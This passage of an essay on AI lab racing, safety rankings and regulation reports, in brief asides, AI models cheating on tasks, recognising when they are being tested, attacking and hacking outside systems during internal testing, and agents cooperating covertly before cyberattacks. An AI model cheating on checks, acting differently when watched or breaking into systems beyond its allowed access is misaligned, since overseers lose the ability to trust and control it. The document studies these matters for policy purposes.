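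The result also depends on the kind of danger. Gan has in mind AI that escapes its developers' control, and publishing may add little to that danger if it slows everyone down. But a lab that publishes a way to build a better hacking model helps criminals as well as its rivals, and no one can withdraw the information later.

### Release now or test first?

*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that can each release an AI system in the first of two periods or wait for the second.

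In Choi and colleagues' model, a safe system earns profits and benefits customers, but an unsafe one may cause great harm, and its maker bears only part of that harm. Releasing the system in the first period reveals whether it is safe, and the maker can withdraw it if it isn't. A firm that waits can run tests, but the results may be wrong. The first firm to release gains a lasting advantage in market share. Choi and colleagues assume that early release loses money on average in the first period, so a firm would need some later benefit to justify it.

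For example, suppose two labs can each expect to earn 8 in the second period if both wait and test. Releasing now costs a lab 4 on average. But if only one lab releases now, it will earn 13 in the second period and its rival will earn only 3.

| | Rival waits | Rival releases now |
|---|---|---|
| A lab that waits expects | 8 | 3 |
| A lab that releases now expects | 9 | 4 |

Each lab does better by releasing now, whatever its rival does. So both release and end up with 4, when they could have had 8 if both had waited, and the public gets two systems that nobody has finished testing.

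Competition can also cause the opposite problem, where labs wait too long to release. If two labs' systems work in much the same way, one lab's release shows the other whether its own system is safe. When tests are poor, this information is so valuable that the labs together might earn most by releasing early. But each would prefer the other to take the risk, so both may wait. Choi and colleagues call this insufficient entry.

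For a given first-mover advantage, the outcome depends on how likely a system is to be unsafe. If the probability is low, the labs race to the bottom. If it is higher, there is too little early release. If it is higher still, neither lab releases early, which also maximises their joint profit, so competition causes no distortion.

A race to the bottom is more likely when competitors use similar technology. A head start is valuable only if the rival's system is also safe, because a rival with an unsafe system has to withdraw anyway. Two labs that use the same methods tend to be safe or unsafe together, so each has more to lose by being late. This is worrying because AI labs use similar methods.

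In some cases there are two equilibria, one in which both labs wait and one in which both release early. In the second, each lab hurries only because it expects the other to. Choi and colleagues call this a race driven by fear of missing out, and it can happen even when the first-mover advantage alone would not force an early release. More precise tests can make the race more or less likely, depending on the other conditions.

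The model also implies a rule for liability. A single lab makes the right choice for society if the share of the harm it pays for equals its share of the total benefit. If customers gain 4 for every 1 that the lab earns, the lab receives a fifth of the benefit and should pay for a fifth of the harm. Making it pay for all the harm would make it too cautious, because it would still receive only a fifth of the benefit.

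When two labs compete, even the right level of liability may not prevent a race to the bottom, because each lab still wants the other's customers. Choi and colleagues suggest reducing the first-mover advantage or making the labs' technologies less alike, but they admit that governments may have few ways to do either. In that case, they think direct regulation of risky releases, as in the EU's AI Act, may be justified. Their argument assumes that a lab can withdraw an unsafe system before it does further harm. Nobody can withdraw a model that people have already downloaded, so releasing downloadable models early is more dangerous.

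### Stopping when a rival can see it

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if every competitor also paused. "I think so," he said. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed but said such a pause would be very hard to enforce. Fudenberg and Koh begin *Racing to Ruin* (2026) with this exchange and ask under what conditions two such labs would stop.

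In this model, two labs advance at the same steady speed, and each can choose to stop permanently. Developing more advanced technology may cause a disaster that ends both labs' profits, but using what they already have is safe. A lab's profits rise with its own technology and fall as its rival's improves. If its rival stands still, a lab should continue as long as further progress raises its profits by a larger percentage than the chance of disaster it adds. For example, a month of progress that carries a 2 per cent risk is worthwhile if it raises profits by 3 per cent, but not if it raises them by 1 per cent.

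Suppose both labs have reached the point where each would stop if the other did, and each can immediately see what the other does. If Lab A stops, Lab B sees this and stops too. Lab A knows this, so neither lab goes further. Fudenberg and Koh also show that the leading lab always goes at least as far as a monopolist would. Competition can therefore be more dangerous than a monopoly, but only up to a definite limit.

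The limit disappears if labs learn too slowly that a rival has stopped. A lab that stopped would then lose ground for a long time before its rival responded, so racing forever becomes an equilibrium, which is certain to end in disaster. If labs detect a stop quickly enough, both eventually stop, though each would rather stop second. Under some conditions on later profits, the average distance they go beyond the limit is then at most roughly proportional to the detection delay.

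Labs may also doubt that their rivals will act sensibly. Fudenberg and Koh let each lab suspect that its rival is a type that will never stop. They then considered the case where each lab would already prefer to stop if the other did.

- If trust is low, every equilibrium is a race to disaster.
- If trust is intermediate, stopping at once and racing to disaster are both possible.
- If trust is high, two sensible labs are very unlikely to race forever.

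When two labs trust each other moderately, detecting sooner whether a rival has stopped can at first do harm. Each lab can wait for proof that the other has stopped before stopping itself, and if both wait, neither stops early. When detection becomes faster still, stopping immediately is worthwhile again because the rival will follow almost at once.

### Keeping pace with safety research

Stopping for good is an extreme choice, and the labs that held back models in 2026 resumed work within weeks. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let two labs choose any speed up to 1 at any time, so a lab can pause temporarily. Safety research advances at a constant rate, g, which is less than 1. There is no danger while the more capable lab stays at or below the level that safety research has reached. Above that level, the risk of disaster per unit of time rises with the gap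 between the two.

One model compares racing at full speed with "pacing", in which two equally capable labs advance in step with safety research. If one lab is behind, it races to catch up, while the leader may go somewhat beyond the safe level and then pause. Catching up adds no danger, because risk in the model depends only on the most capable technology.

Suppose α is the rate at which a lab's own progress raises its profits and β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them. Two level labs that race see their profits grow at α − β. If they pace, their profits grow at g(α − β). With a constant risk of disaster beyond the safe level, pacing forever is at least as good for them as racing forever if

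hazard rate ≥ (1 − g)(α − β).

For example, if racing would make both labs' profits grow at 20 per cent a year and safety advances at half the labs' top speed, pacing lowers that growth by 10 percentage points. Pacing then pays only if racing carries a hazard rate of at least 10 per cent a year.

The labs may race even when pacing would be better for both. Fudenberg and Koh compared racing with permanent pacing and found that only racing is an equilibrium when the risk is low, both are when it is intermediate, and only pacing is when it is high. Faster safety research and more patient labs also favour pacing, although racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety research advances almost as fast as the labs.

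The size of the danger matters here because restraint can prevent the disaster, unlike in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, where the risk cancels out. A safeguard that makes accidents somewhat less likely could therefore move two labs from pacing to racing, much as partly improving safety could lead Stafford's rival states to deploy sooner. Safety research that raises the safe level faster has the opposite effect.

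Labs also need to know about each other's unreleased AI models. In another version of the model, new capability stays hidden for a fixed time until deployment, and only then earns profits and creates risk. A longer delay lets a lab that stops holding back build a larger lead before its rival can react, which makes pacing harder to sustain. Frontier labs use new AI models internally before selling them, so a rival's latest benchmark scores may be a poor guide to whether it is still holding back.

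### Why information helps in some models and harms in others

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that teams often take more risks when they know how capable their rivals are. But in Fudenberg and Koh's models, watching a rival usually makes restraint easier.

The models differ mainly in whether a lab can respond to its rival. In Armstrong's race, each team chooses its level of safety once, so it cannot respond if a rival cuts safety. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, a lab that slows down can see whether its rival follows, and a lab that breaks away knows that its rival will notice. Information about rivals can then make restraint worthwhile, as well as encourage a close race.

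Benchmark scores don't show whether a rival has paused a training run or is about to start a larger one. To make mutual restraint easier, labs would need a timely and trustworthy way to show what they are training without revealing their methods.

Even that might not be enough between labs that only partly trust each other, because faster detection can lead both to wait for proof.

### An experiment on people who fall behind

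All of these models assume that labs calculate their best choice. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) instead observed what people do. They recruited participants online, paired them and asked each to run a company in a technology race. Their main analysis covers 338 people and 2,888 choices.

In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moved a player's company forward one step, and Unsafe moved it one and a half. Unsafe also earned more points immediately, 2.4 instead of 1 against a Safe rival and 2 instead of 0.6 against an Unsafe one. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each round. The company that had gone furthest at the end won 100 points.

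A winner who had chosen Unsafe could suffer a setback and lose all the points from the race, a risk the loser did not face. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent. With a maximum of 90 per cent, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in six rounds out of nine had a 60 per cent chance of a setback.

Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main hypotheses in advance, and the data supported neither. People were no more careful when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent. Their attitude to risk, measured beforehand with a choice between gambles, didn't predict how often they chose Unsafe.

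When the researchers then looked for other patterns, the clearest was that people copied their rivals. When the race was level and a player had last chosen Safe, the player's odds of choosing Unsafe next were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had chosen Unsafe. That would raise a 50 per cent chance to about 65 per cent.

The evidence that people took more risks when they fell behind is weaker, despite the paper's title. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, each step of lead reduced the odds of choosing Unsafe by about 26 per cent in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048). In another version the effect was smaller and could easily have been due to chance. After a round in which a player had chosen Unsafe and the rival Safe, being ahead was estimated to go with slightly more Unsafe choices.

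The experiment also had no group without a rival, so we can't tell from it how much risk-taking the competition caused. Unsafe paid more in every round, and some people would probably have chosen it even without a race. A setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas much of the harm from an AI disaster would fall on others. People tended to copy a rival's choice of Safe as well as Unsafe, so the copying is consistent with both mutual restraint and a race to the bottom.

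### The same race played by language models

Language models are cheap to test in large numbers, so researchers could use them to study races under many market structures if the models behaved enough like people. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven models play the same two-player race in August and compared 60 players' records from each model with 340 from the human experiment.

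Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56 per cent of the time. The rate was 17 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, 22 and 33 per cent for two Claude models from Anthropic, and between 73 and 83 per cent for three of Google's Gemini models.

GPT-5.4-nano came close to the human average at 54 per cent, but it played differently. People responded mainly to their rival's previous move, while no single factor predicted this model's choices well. People also varied far more. Pham and colleagues sorted the records into 11 groups by pattern of play and found people in all 11 but Claude Opus 5 in only two.

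A model can also choose a legal move without understanding the game. In a separate check, a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time, but worked out the current state of the race only 37 per cent of the time and the expected payoff 17 per cent. Larger models may do better. In another test, replacing the words Safe and Unsafe with the letters P and Q changed how models responded to the story around the game, and the effect depended on which letter meant Safe.

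Pham and colleagues also ran races with three, four and five players, which the human experiment had not included. The rate of Unsafe choices did not rise or fall steadily with the number of players. With a neutral prompt, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20 per cent of the time when leading and 33 per cent when last. When the prompt described the company's boss as fond of risk, leaders chose it more often than players in last place, 63 per cent of the time against 50. A sentence in the prompt made more difference than a player's position, so we can learn little from these races about how real labs would respond to a fourth or fifth competitor.

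### The direction of each market feature

The strongest agreement in the 2026 work is that labs take more risks when being first is worth more, whether they are choosing their speed or a release date. This work shows less than Armstrong's or Stafford's models did about how the closeness of the race affects risk, because most of the new models start with labs that are level. The effect of the number of labs on safety remains disputed and depends largely on whether each lab adds its own danger.

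| Feature | Model or experiment | Effect on safety |
|---|---|---|
| More labs | Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | Worse, when labs share a fixed pool of resources |
| More labs | Gan | Worse overall, though each lab may slow down after the third |
| More labs | Polborn | Worse with a second lab, then better if labs fear disaster much more than losing |
| Closer rivals | Fudenberg and Koh, model of pacing | No added danger while a follower catches up |
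| Closer rivals | Fernández Domingos and Han | Possibly better, since people who were behind may take more risks |
| More similar technology | Choi and colleagues | Worse, because a race to release early becomes more likely |
| Larger prize for being first | Gan | Worse, because labs do more capability research |
| Larger first-mover advantage | Choi and colleagues | Worse, because labs release before they finish testing |
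| Faster news that a rival has stopped | Fudenberg and Koh, model of stopping | Usually better, but sometimes worse when trust is intermediate |
| Hidden capability | Fudenberg and Koh, model of pacing | Worse, because a lab can build a lead unseen |
| Immediate sharing of all findings | Gan | Better, if no lab keeps research private |
| Labs count all the hazard from their own research | Gan | Better, but less so than removing the prize in the main example |
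| Liability in line with a lab's share of the benefit | Choi and colleagues | Better for a single lab, but two labs may still release too early |

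## Scoring safety and binding all labs to common rules, 2024–2026

A lab may neglect safety work because customers can't see it, or because a lab that slows down alone falls behind. Published safety scores could make the work visible, and rules that bind every lab could remove the penalty for slowing down. By December 2026 researchers and governments had tried both, but most of the scores were only months old, and most of the rules were voluntary or not yet in force.

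### Five safety rankings

Many safety tests existed in 2024, but labs rarely used the same ones. *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) cites a count of 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018, only 12 of which had been used on leading models by March 2024. A lab could report only the tests on which its model did well, as computer makers did with speed tests before SPEC. By the end of 2026, at least five organisations were ranking labs or their models on safety by a common method.

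FAR.AI, a non-profit research group in Berkeley, launched its leaderboard in July 2026 to estimate what an attacker would have to spend to get a model to help reliably with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. An attack on a model counts as reliable if it works on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a field. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) puts the cost at $58 for xAI's Grok 4.5 and under $300 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found no reliable attack on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one would cost more than $14,000. These figures assume an attacker who makes little effort, and an expert could probably do more.

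Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for weaknesses, has 17 benchmarks in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, on subjects from weapons to flattery. It keeps the questions private so that labs can't train on them. The table shows the tracker's results for three models in November 2026. The weapons figure is the chance that a single attempt to get round the safeguards succeeds, and the cheating figure is the share of runs in which the model cheated on an ordinary task.

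| | GPT-6.2 Astra | GPT-6.2 Sol | Gemini 4 Neon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons | 1.4% | 2.3% | 5.7% |
| Biological weapons | 2.9% | 3.3% | 6.2% |
| Cheating | 0.8% | 1.1% | 8.0% |

Attackers can try repeatedly, so a success rate of a few per cent per attempt understates the risk. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 20 would defeat GPT-6.2 Astra's chemical safeguards at least once about 25 per cent of the time, and Gemini 4 Neon's about 69 per cent of the time.

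Arena, the company behind the LMArena rankings, published its first safety ranking on 3 December. Arena took 735 dangerous requests from 180,000 real conversations and gave them to 15 open-weight models, which anyone can download. 凤凰网's *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026) reports that the models complied in 15 per cent of runs on average. The rate was 3.6 per cent for Inkling 2 Small, from the American company Thinking Machines, and 44.2 per cent for M3.1 Flash, from the Chinese company MiniMax. When given each request five times, the models complied at least once with 28.8 per cent of the requests. In 29.5 per cent of cases, a model refused only after it had already taken an action, so a test that checked only final answers would have made it look safer than it was.

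A model that refused everything would look perfectly safe in a test made up only of harmful requests. Artificial Analysis, which compares AI models for buyers, therefore also tests whether models answer harmless requests on the same subjects, though it gives refusals more weight. Its *Toward a safer future* (2026) explains that the safety index covers only harms that almost everyone condemns and leaves out bias and manipulation, where the right response is a matter of judgement.

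The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that wants to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades companies instead of models. For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven outside experts assessed nine companies on 37 indicators, including their published plans, protection for whistleblowers and research on controlling very capable AI. Anthropic came first with a C+, and three failed.

| Ranking | What it scores | Coverage | Who is behind it |
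|---|---|---|---|
| FAR.AI | Cost of defeating a model's safeguards | 4 models | A charity that relies on donations |
| Gray Swan | Misuse, cheating and other behaviour | 78 model reports | A company that sells tests to labs |
| Arena | Carrying out dangerous requests | 15 open-weight models | A company with investors and AI labs as customers |
| Artificial Analysis | Refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones | 56 models | A company, with Nvidia and Microsoft as partners in classifying risks |
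| Future of Life Institute | Company policies and practices | 9 companies | A charity that also campaigns on AI policy |

Gray Swan has the most obvious conflict of interest. In *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship*, it offers labs findings they can cite in their own safety reports. One of its founders, Zico Kolter, is on OpenAI's board, according to PulseAugur's *Gray Swan tackles AI security risks with advanced red teaming tools*. CNMO科技's *OpenAI宣布知名AI末日论者加入董事会 安全审查持续收紧* (2026) adds that Kolter leads the board committee with the final say on OpenAI's releases. OpenAI's models do well on the tracker. Favouritism probably doesn't explain this, because FAR.AI, which relies on philanthropic funding, also found an OpenAI model much harder to break than one of Google's.

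### When a safety score measures something else

Suppose a safety benchmark asks a model whether popular myths are true. A larger model will know more and score higher, even if its developer has done no extra safety work. The developer can then advertise an ordinary gain in capability as progress on safety, which *Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) calls "safetywashing".

Ren and co-authors combined each model's results on ordinary capability tests into one score and checked how closely safety benchmark results correlated with it. Many correlated strongly, so rewarding labs for doing well on those benchmarks would mostly reward capability a second time. But a low correlation doesn't prove that a benchmark is good, because a random score would also be uncorrelated with capability and would give a buyer no information about safety.

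Tests of safeguards seem less vulnerable to this problem, because labs with similarly capable models get very different results. Gemini 3 Pro, which Google released in late 2025, led nearly all the general capability benchmarks but trailed other leading models on safety, according to AI Safety Newsletter's *Evaluating Frontier Models, New Gemini and Claude, Preemption is Back*. FAR.AI attributes the strongest safeguards it tested to more than a year of steady investment, and says every weakness it found has a known defence. If so, a lab could improve a poor score by doing safety work.

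A model may also behave better because it recognises a test, much as some phones switched to a faster mode when they detected 3DMark. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) gave models transcripts of tests and of real use. Shown one of each, the best model would have picked out the test about 83 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for people. That doesn't prove models change their behaviour, but it gives testers a reason to make tests realistic. Arena's use of real requests should help, but a capable model might notice that Arena's sandbox has no internet connection or real accounts.

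Even an accurate score may leave out the most important danger. GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the two best models on FAR.AI's leaderboard in July 2026, yet it often attacked the surrounding systems when OpenAI tested it without its usual safeguards. FAR.AI measured how well a model's safeguards hold up against malicious users, which is weak evidence of what the model might do on its own inside the lab.

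The Future of Life Institute's index covers more of what happens inside a company, but it relies largely on public documents and what companies choose to tell it. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that four of the nine companies did not answer its survey. The index also lists ways for each company to raise its future score "with relatively modest effort", such as publishing a full safety framework. Some of this advice would be useful even without a score, but a company could raise its score by publishing a framework without giving its safety team more staff or computing power.

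### Has a ranking made any lab safer?

Of these rankings, only the index is old enough to show a trend. The earlier scores come from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025). The scale runs from 0 to 4.3.

| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 |
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | 1.12 | 0.88 |
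| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 |

Seven of the eight scores fell. Some of the changes are too small to mean much. OpenAI dropped from a C+ to a C because its score fell by 0.03, and the institute had added indicators since the previous scoring. But the ranking clearly didn't prompt companies in general to improve. The index also found that its three highest-ranked companies and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to pause.

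Meta got an F in the first index in 2024, according to *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*, a forum post that quotes the magazine IEEE Spectrum. By July 2026 it had a D+, partly because it had published a more detailed safety framework. Meta is the best candidate for a company that responded to the ranking, but the law may explain its improvement better. The institute notes that Meta and four other companies published or updated their frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the United States and Europe.

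There is slightly better evidence that the index led companies to disclose more. Five of them completed its survey in December 2025, which Cumming (2025), in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, describes as a first. However, Cumming works for the institute, and a company can answer a survey without making its models safer.

Safeguards have improved over the past few years. AISI found that the best-protected models had become harder to break, although they still had vulnerabilities. It reported this before FAR.AI's leaderboard existed, so an improvement after July 2026 could continue the earlier trend. Researchers could isolate a ranking's effect by comparing the safeguards it covers with similar ones it doesn't cover in the same lab's models, before and after the ranking appears. The autumn 2026 rankings are too new for this comparison.

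### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the four layers of control that companies should set up if they train and deploy frontier models.

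1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and how it behaves, including whether it hacks into outside systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor also assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that the company acts on them.

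The accord imposes no penalties and sets no limit on speed. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Anthropic's Dario Amodei called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety. The text leaves open the option of making the measures law.

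An audit of this kind mainly gives a lab a reason to keep its promises. Suppose Lab A promises to test each model for four weeks and Lab B promises to test for one. If both keep their promises, an auditor can give both a clean report, and Lab B still releases three weeks sooner. Without a minimum standard, audits could even make labs more cautious about what they promise.

The layers also depend on managers listening. Basu writes that on the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Giving the safety team direct access to the board might help in such a case. But OpenAI already had a board committee with the final say on releases, and the July break-in happened during an internal test, before there was a release to approve.

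Because rivals signed the accord together, it could give each lab more confidence that the others will be careful too, especially if the labs had to publish their audits. In August the government announced a related framework for evaluating frontier models' capabilities but did not release it, according to Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026), in *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks*. Until it is released, outsiders can't check whether a lab meets its standard.

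### Laws in California, New York and Illinois

Three American states have gone further and passed laws that bind large frontier developers. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describe the main duties.

| State | In force | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| California | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
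| New York | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois | January 2027 | Similar duties, with annual independent audits from 2028 |

Disclosure makes some hidden safety work visible, gives a lab more reason to follow its own rules, and shows it what its rivals have promised. A duty to report incidents gives the lab a further reason to prevent them, since it can no longer keep them quiet. But it also gives the lab a reason not to look hard for incidents, because it can't report one it never noticed. Whistleblower protection helps if employees know about a problem that managers would prefer to ignore.

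New York's penalties are small for the companies its law covers. The maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, and the law applies to companies with annual revenue above $500 million, or about $1.4 million a day. Such a company might rationally accept the fine if breaking the rule let it release a model a week earlier. Bad publicity or the threat of a tougher law may deter it more.

These laws may not last in their present form. The AI Safety Newsletter describes attempts in Congress to stop states from regulating AI, including a proposed ten-year ban that senators defeated. In a late 2025 poll, 57 per cent of American voters opposed adding such a ban to that year's defence bill.

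### Liability and minimum standards

The state fines punish a company for breaking specific duties. Liability makes the company pay for harm, which gives it a reason to prevent even dangers that no regulator has thought of. But liability works only if victims can trace the harm to a company that can afford to pay, and in Choi and colleagues' model it may not stop two rivals from rushing.

A minimum standard applies before anyone is hurt. FAR.AI has published one for safeguards that includes only defences at least one developer already uses in its products. FAR.AI suggests that governments could refuse to buy models that fall short. When selling to those governments, a lab could then no longer save money by leaving out a defence that its competitors pay for.

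A lab that invents a better defence could then expect the rising standard to require its rivals to adopt it too, which makes inventing one less of a competitive disadvantage. But a lab that already meets the standard has no new reason to exceed it. And a standard based on current practice can't help when all the labs share the same weakness.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor?

The accord's four layers don't stop a lab from choosing and paying its own auditor, the arrangement that seems to have made New York's garages lenient. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a "giant loophole" in the accord and asks who audits the auditors. The question is fair, though Desai's company sells accredited AI assessments and would probably gain from stricter rules about who may do them.

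OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, introduces Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as outside organisations that assess its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. OpenAI's own rules for the programme cover conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods, disputes and publication. The assessors see far more than a public leaderboard shows, and they have reputations to protect. But OpenAI still decides whom to invite, so an assessor that hopes for another invitation has a reason to soften its criticism.

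Charitable funding doesn't fully remove the dependence. Redwood Research, a non-profit that investigated the Hugging Face break-in, runs on a $36 million grant from the funder Coefficient Giving. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that the next, much larger wave of this money depends on two stock-market listings. Even if donors whose fortunes consist of AI shares never interfered, critics of the labs would still depend on the labs' success for their income.

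A better method is for someone other than the lab to choose the auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat in which some factories got a randomly assigned pollution auditor, paid from a central fund, and inspectors rechecked some of the readings. These auditors were about 80 per cent less likely than the usual ones to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories reduced their pollution. An AI regulator could similarly collect a fee from every lab and choose the auditors itself. It would have fewer auditors to choose from than in Gujarat, because few organisations can test a frontier model and most of those already work with the labs.

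### Slowing every lab at once

Audits and disclosure do not limit a lab's speed, and Gan's estimates suggest that a common speed limit would reduce the risk far more. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the American government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. NPR's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026) reports that Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman called for a slowdown in September.

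In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposed legislation that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the labs and let the government block risky training. A lab with a much stronger new model would also have to wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using it to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

The waiting period would put Lab A at less of a disadvantage if it spent an extra month on testing, since Lab B would have to wait too. The wait would also apply to a model's use inside the lab, where safeguards have often been weakest. It wouldn't necessarily stop the lab from selling the model to customers.

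The rule's effect depends on how long a lab would otherwise take to go from one much stronger model to the next. If that takes 150 days, a 75-day wait cuts the pace by a third. If AI shortens the work to 75 days, the same wait halves the pace. The rule therefore becomes more restrictive as AI research speeds up, which is probably when people would most want it to.

The hard part is deciding when a model is "much stronger". If the law used a benchmark score, a lab could avoid the wait by making its new model do badly on that benchmark, or by advancing in several steps, each too small to count. Labs currently try to score as high as they can, but such a rule would give them a reason to hide what their models can do. Evaluators inside the lab could look at the training itself, which may be why Amodei's plan includes them.

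### Antitrust law

Labs could try to agree among themselves to slow down, but competition law restricts agreements between rivals. An agreement by three companies to delay their products looks much like a cartel, even if they want to prevent a disaster. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work, but the Supreme Court rejected the defence. Under American antitrust law, companies generally can't justify an agreement by arguing that competition itself is harmful.

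There is good reason to be suspicious of such agreements, because rivals that meet to discuss safety can agree to do less of it. The signatories of the White House accord have promised to meet regularly to set standards. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the largest American carmakers of conspiring to delay equipment that reduced pollution, and they settled without admitting to a conspiracy.

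The antitrust objection doesn't apply to every form of cooperation. Labs can usually develop a test together or warn each other about a flaw, and any lab can slow down on its own and announce it. They can also lobby together for a law, and obeying that law is not a conspiracy. So antitrust is a serious obstacle to a private pact on speed, but much less of one to Amodei's proposal.

### The charge that rules protect the leaders

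According to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026), Sacks called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry uses regulation for its own benefit. In *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, Stokel-Walker (2026) points out that the big American labs are warning of danger just as cheaper Chinese open-weight models threaten their business.

Rules can protect large companies from smaller competitors. If audits and reports cost $5 million a year, that is 1 per cent of revenue for a company earning $500 million but 0.05 per cent for one earning $10 billion. New York's revenue threshold spares small firms this expense, although it might exempt a small firm with a dangerous model.

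A licence that only the largest labs could afford would protect the leaders, but a compulsory wait that applied only to the strongest models would delay them and give their followers time to catch up. A leader that only wanted to keep its position would have little reason to ask for such a wait.

The industry has also spent heavily to prevent regulation. *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC* (Yildirim, 2026) describes Leading the Future, a political fund that has spent tens of millions of dollars, partly on campaigns against candidates who want stricter AI rules. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had promised it $50 million before he reportedly withdrew his support. Their pledge suggests that regulation does not simply favour the big labs. The companies' interests evidently conflict, and their motives are a poor guide to whether a particular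 rule would work.

### Open-weight models and foreign labs

Customers who dislike the price or restrictions of a regulated model can switch to an open-weight model, which anyone can download. Whitehead (2026), in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, reports that open-weight models did worst in a comparison of models' behavior as agents. Developers can't add a filter to these models or withdraw them after people have copied them. An attacker who fails with one model can try another, which is why FAR.AI argues that security depends on the weakest frontier model the attacker can access.

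Arena's results suggest that open-weight models needn't comply with dangerous requests so often, since the safest did so in under 4 per cent of runs. A common standard could bring the others closer to that rate, though users can retrain a downloaded model to remove its refusals. Rules for the leading labs would still be useful, because the most dangerous abilities usually appear in their models first. A delay of several months before others can copy an ability gives organisations such as hospitals and software companies time to fix the weaknesses it exposes.

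A state law or an American accord can't slow a foreign lab that does no business in the United States, and none of the accord's signatories is Chinese or European. Strict regulation at home isn't enough either. Europe has some of the world's most demanding AI rules, yet the French company Mistral came last in the July index. However, the institute gathered its evidence before the main compliance deadlines.

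How much this matters depends on the size of the lead. If China's DeepSeek is four to ten months behind, as its ARC-AGI-2 score suggests, one wait of 75 days would leave the American labs ahead, but three in a row would take more than seven months and might erase the lead. Followers would probably slow down too, because they learn from the leaders' models, but nobody knows by how much. A short wait could therefore begin in one country, but a longer series would need the kind of international effort that the July letter requested, and a way for each side to check what the other is training.
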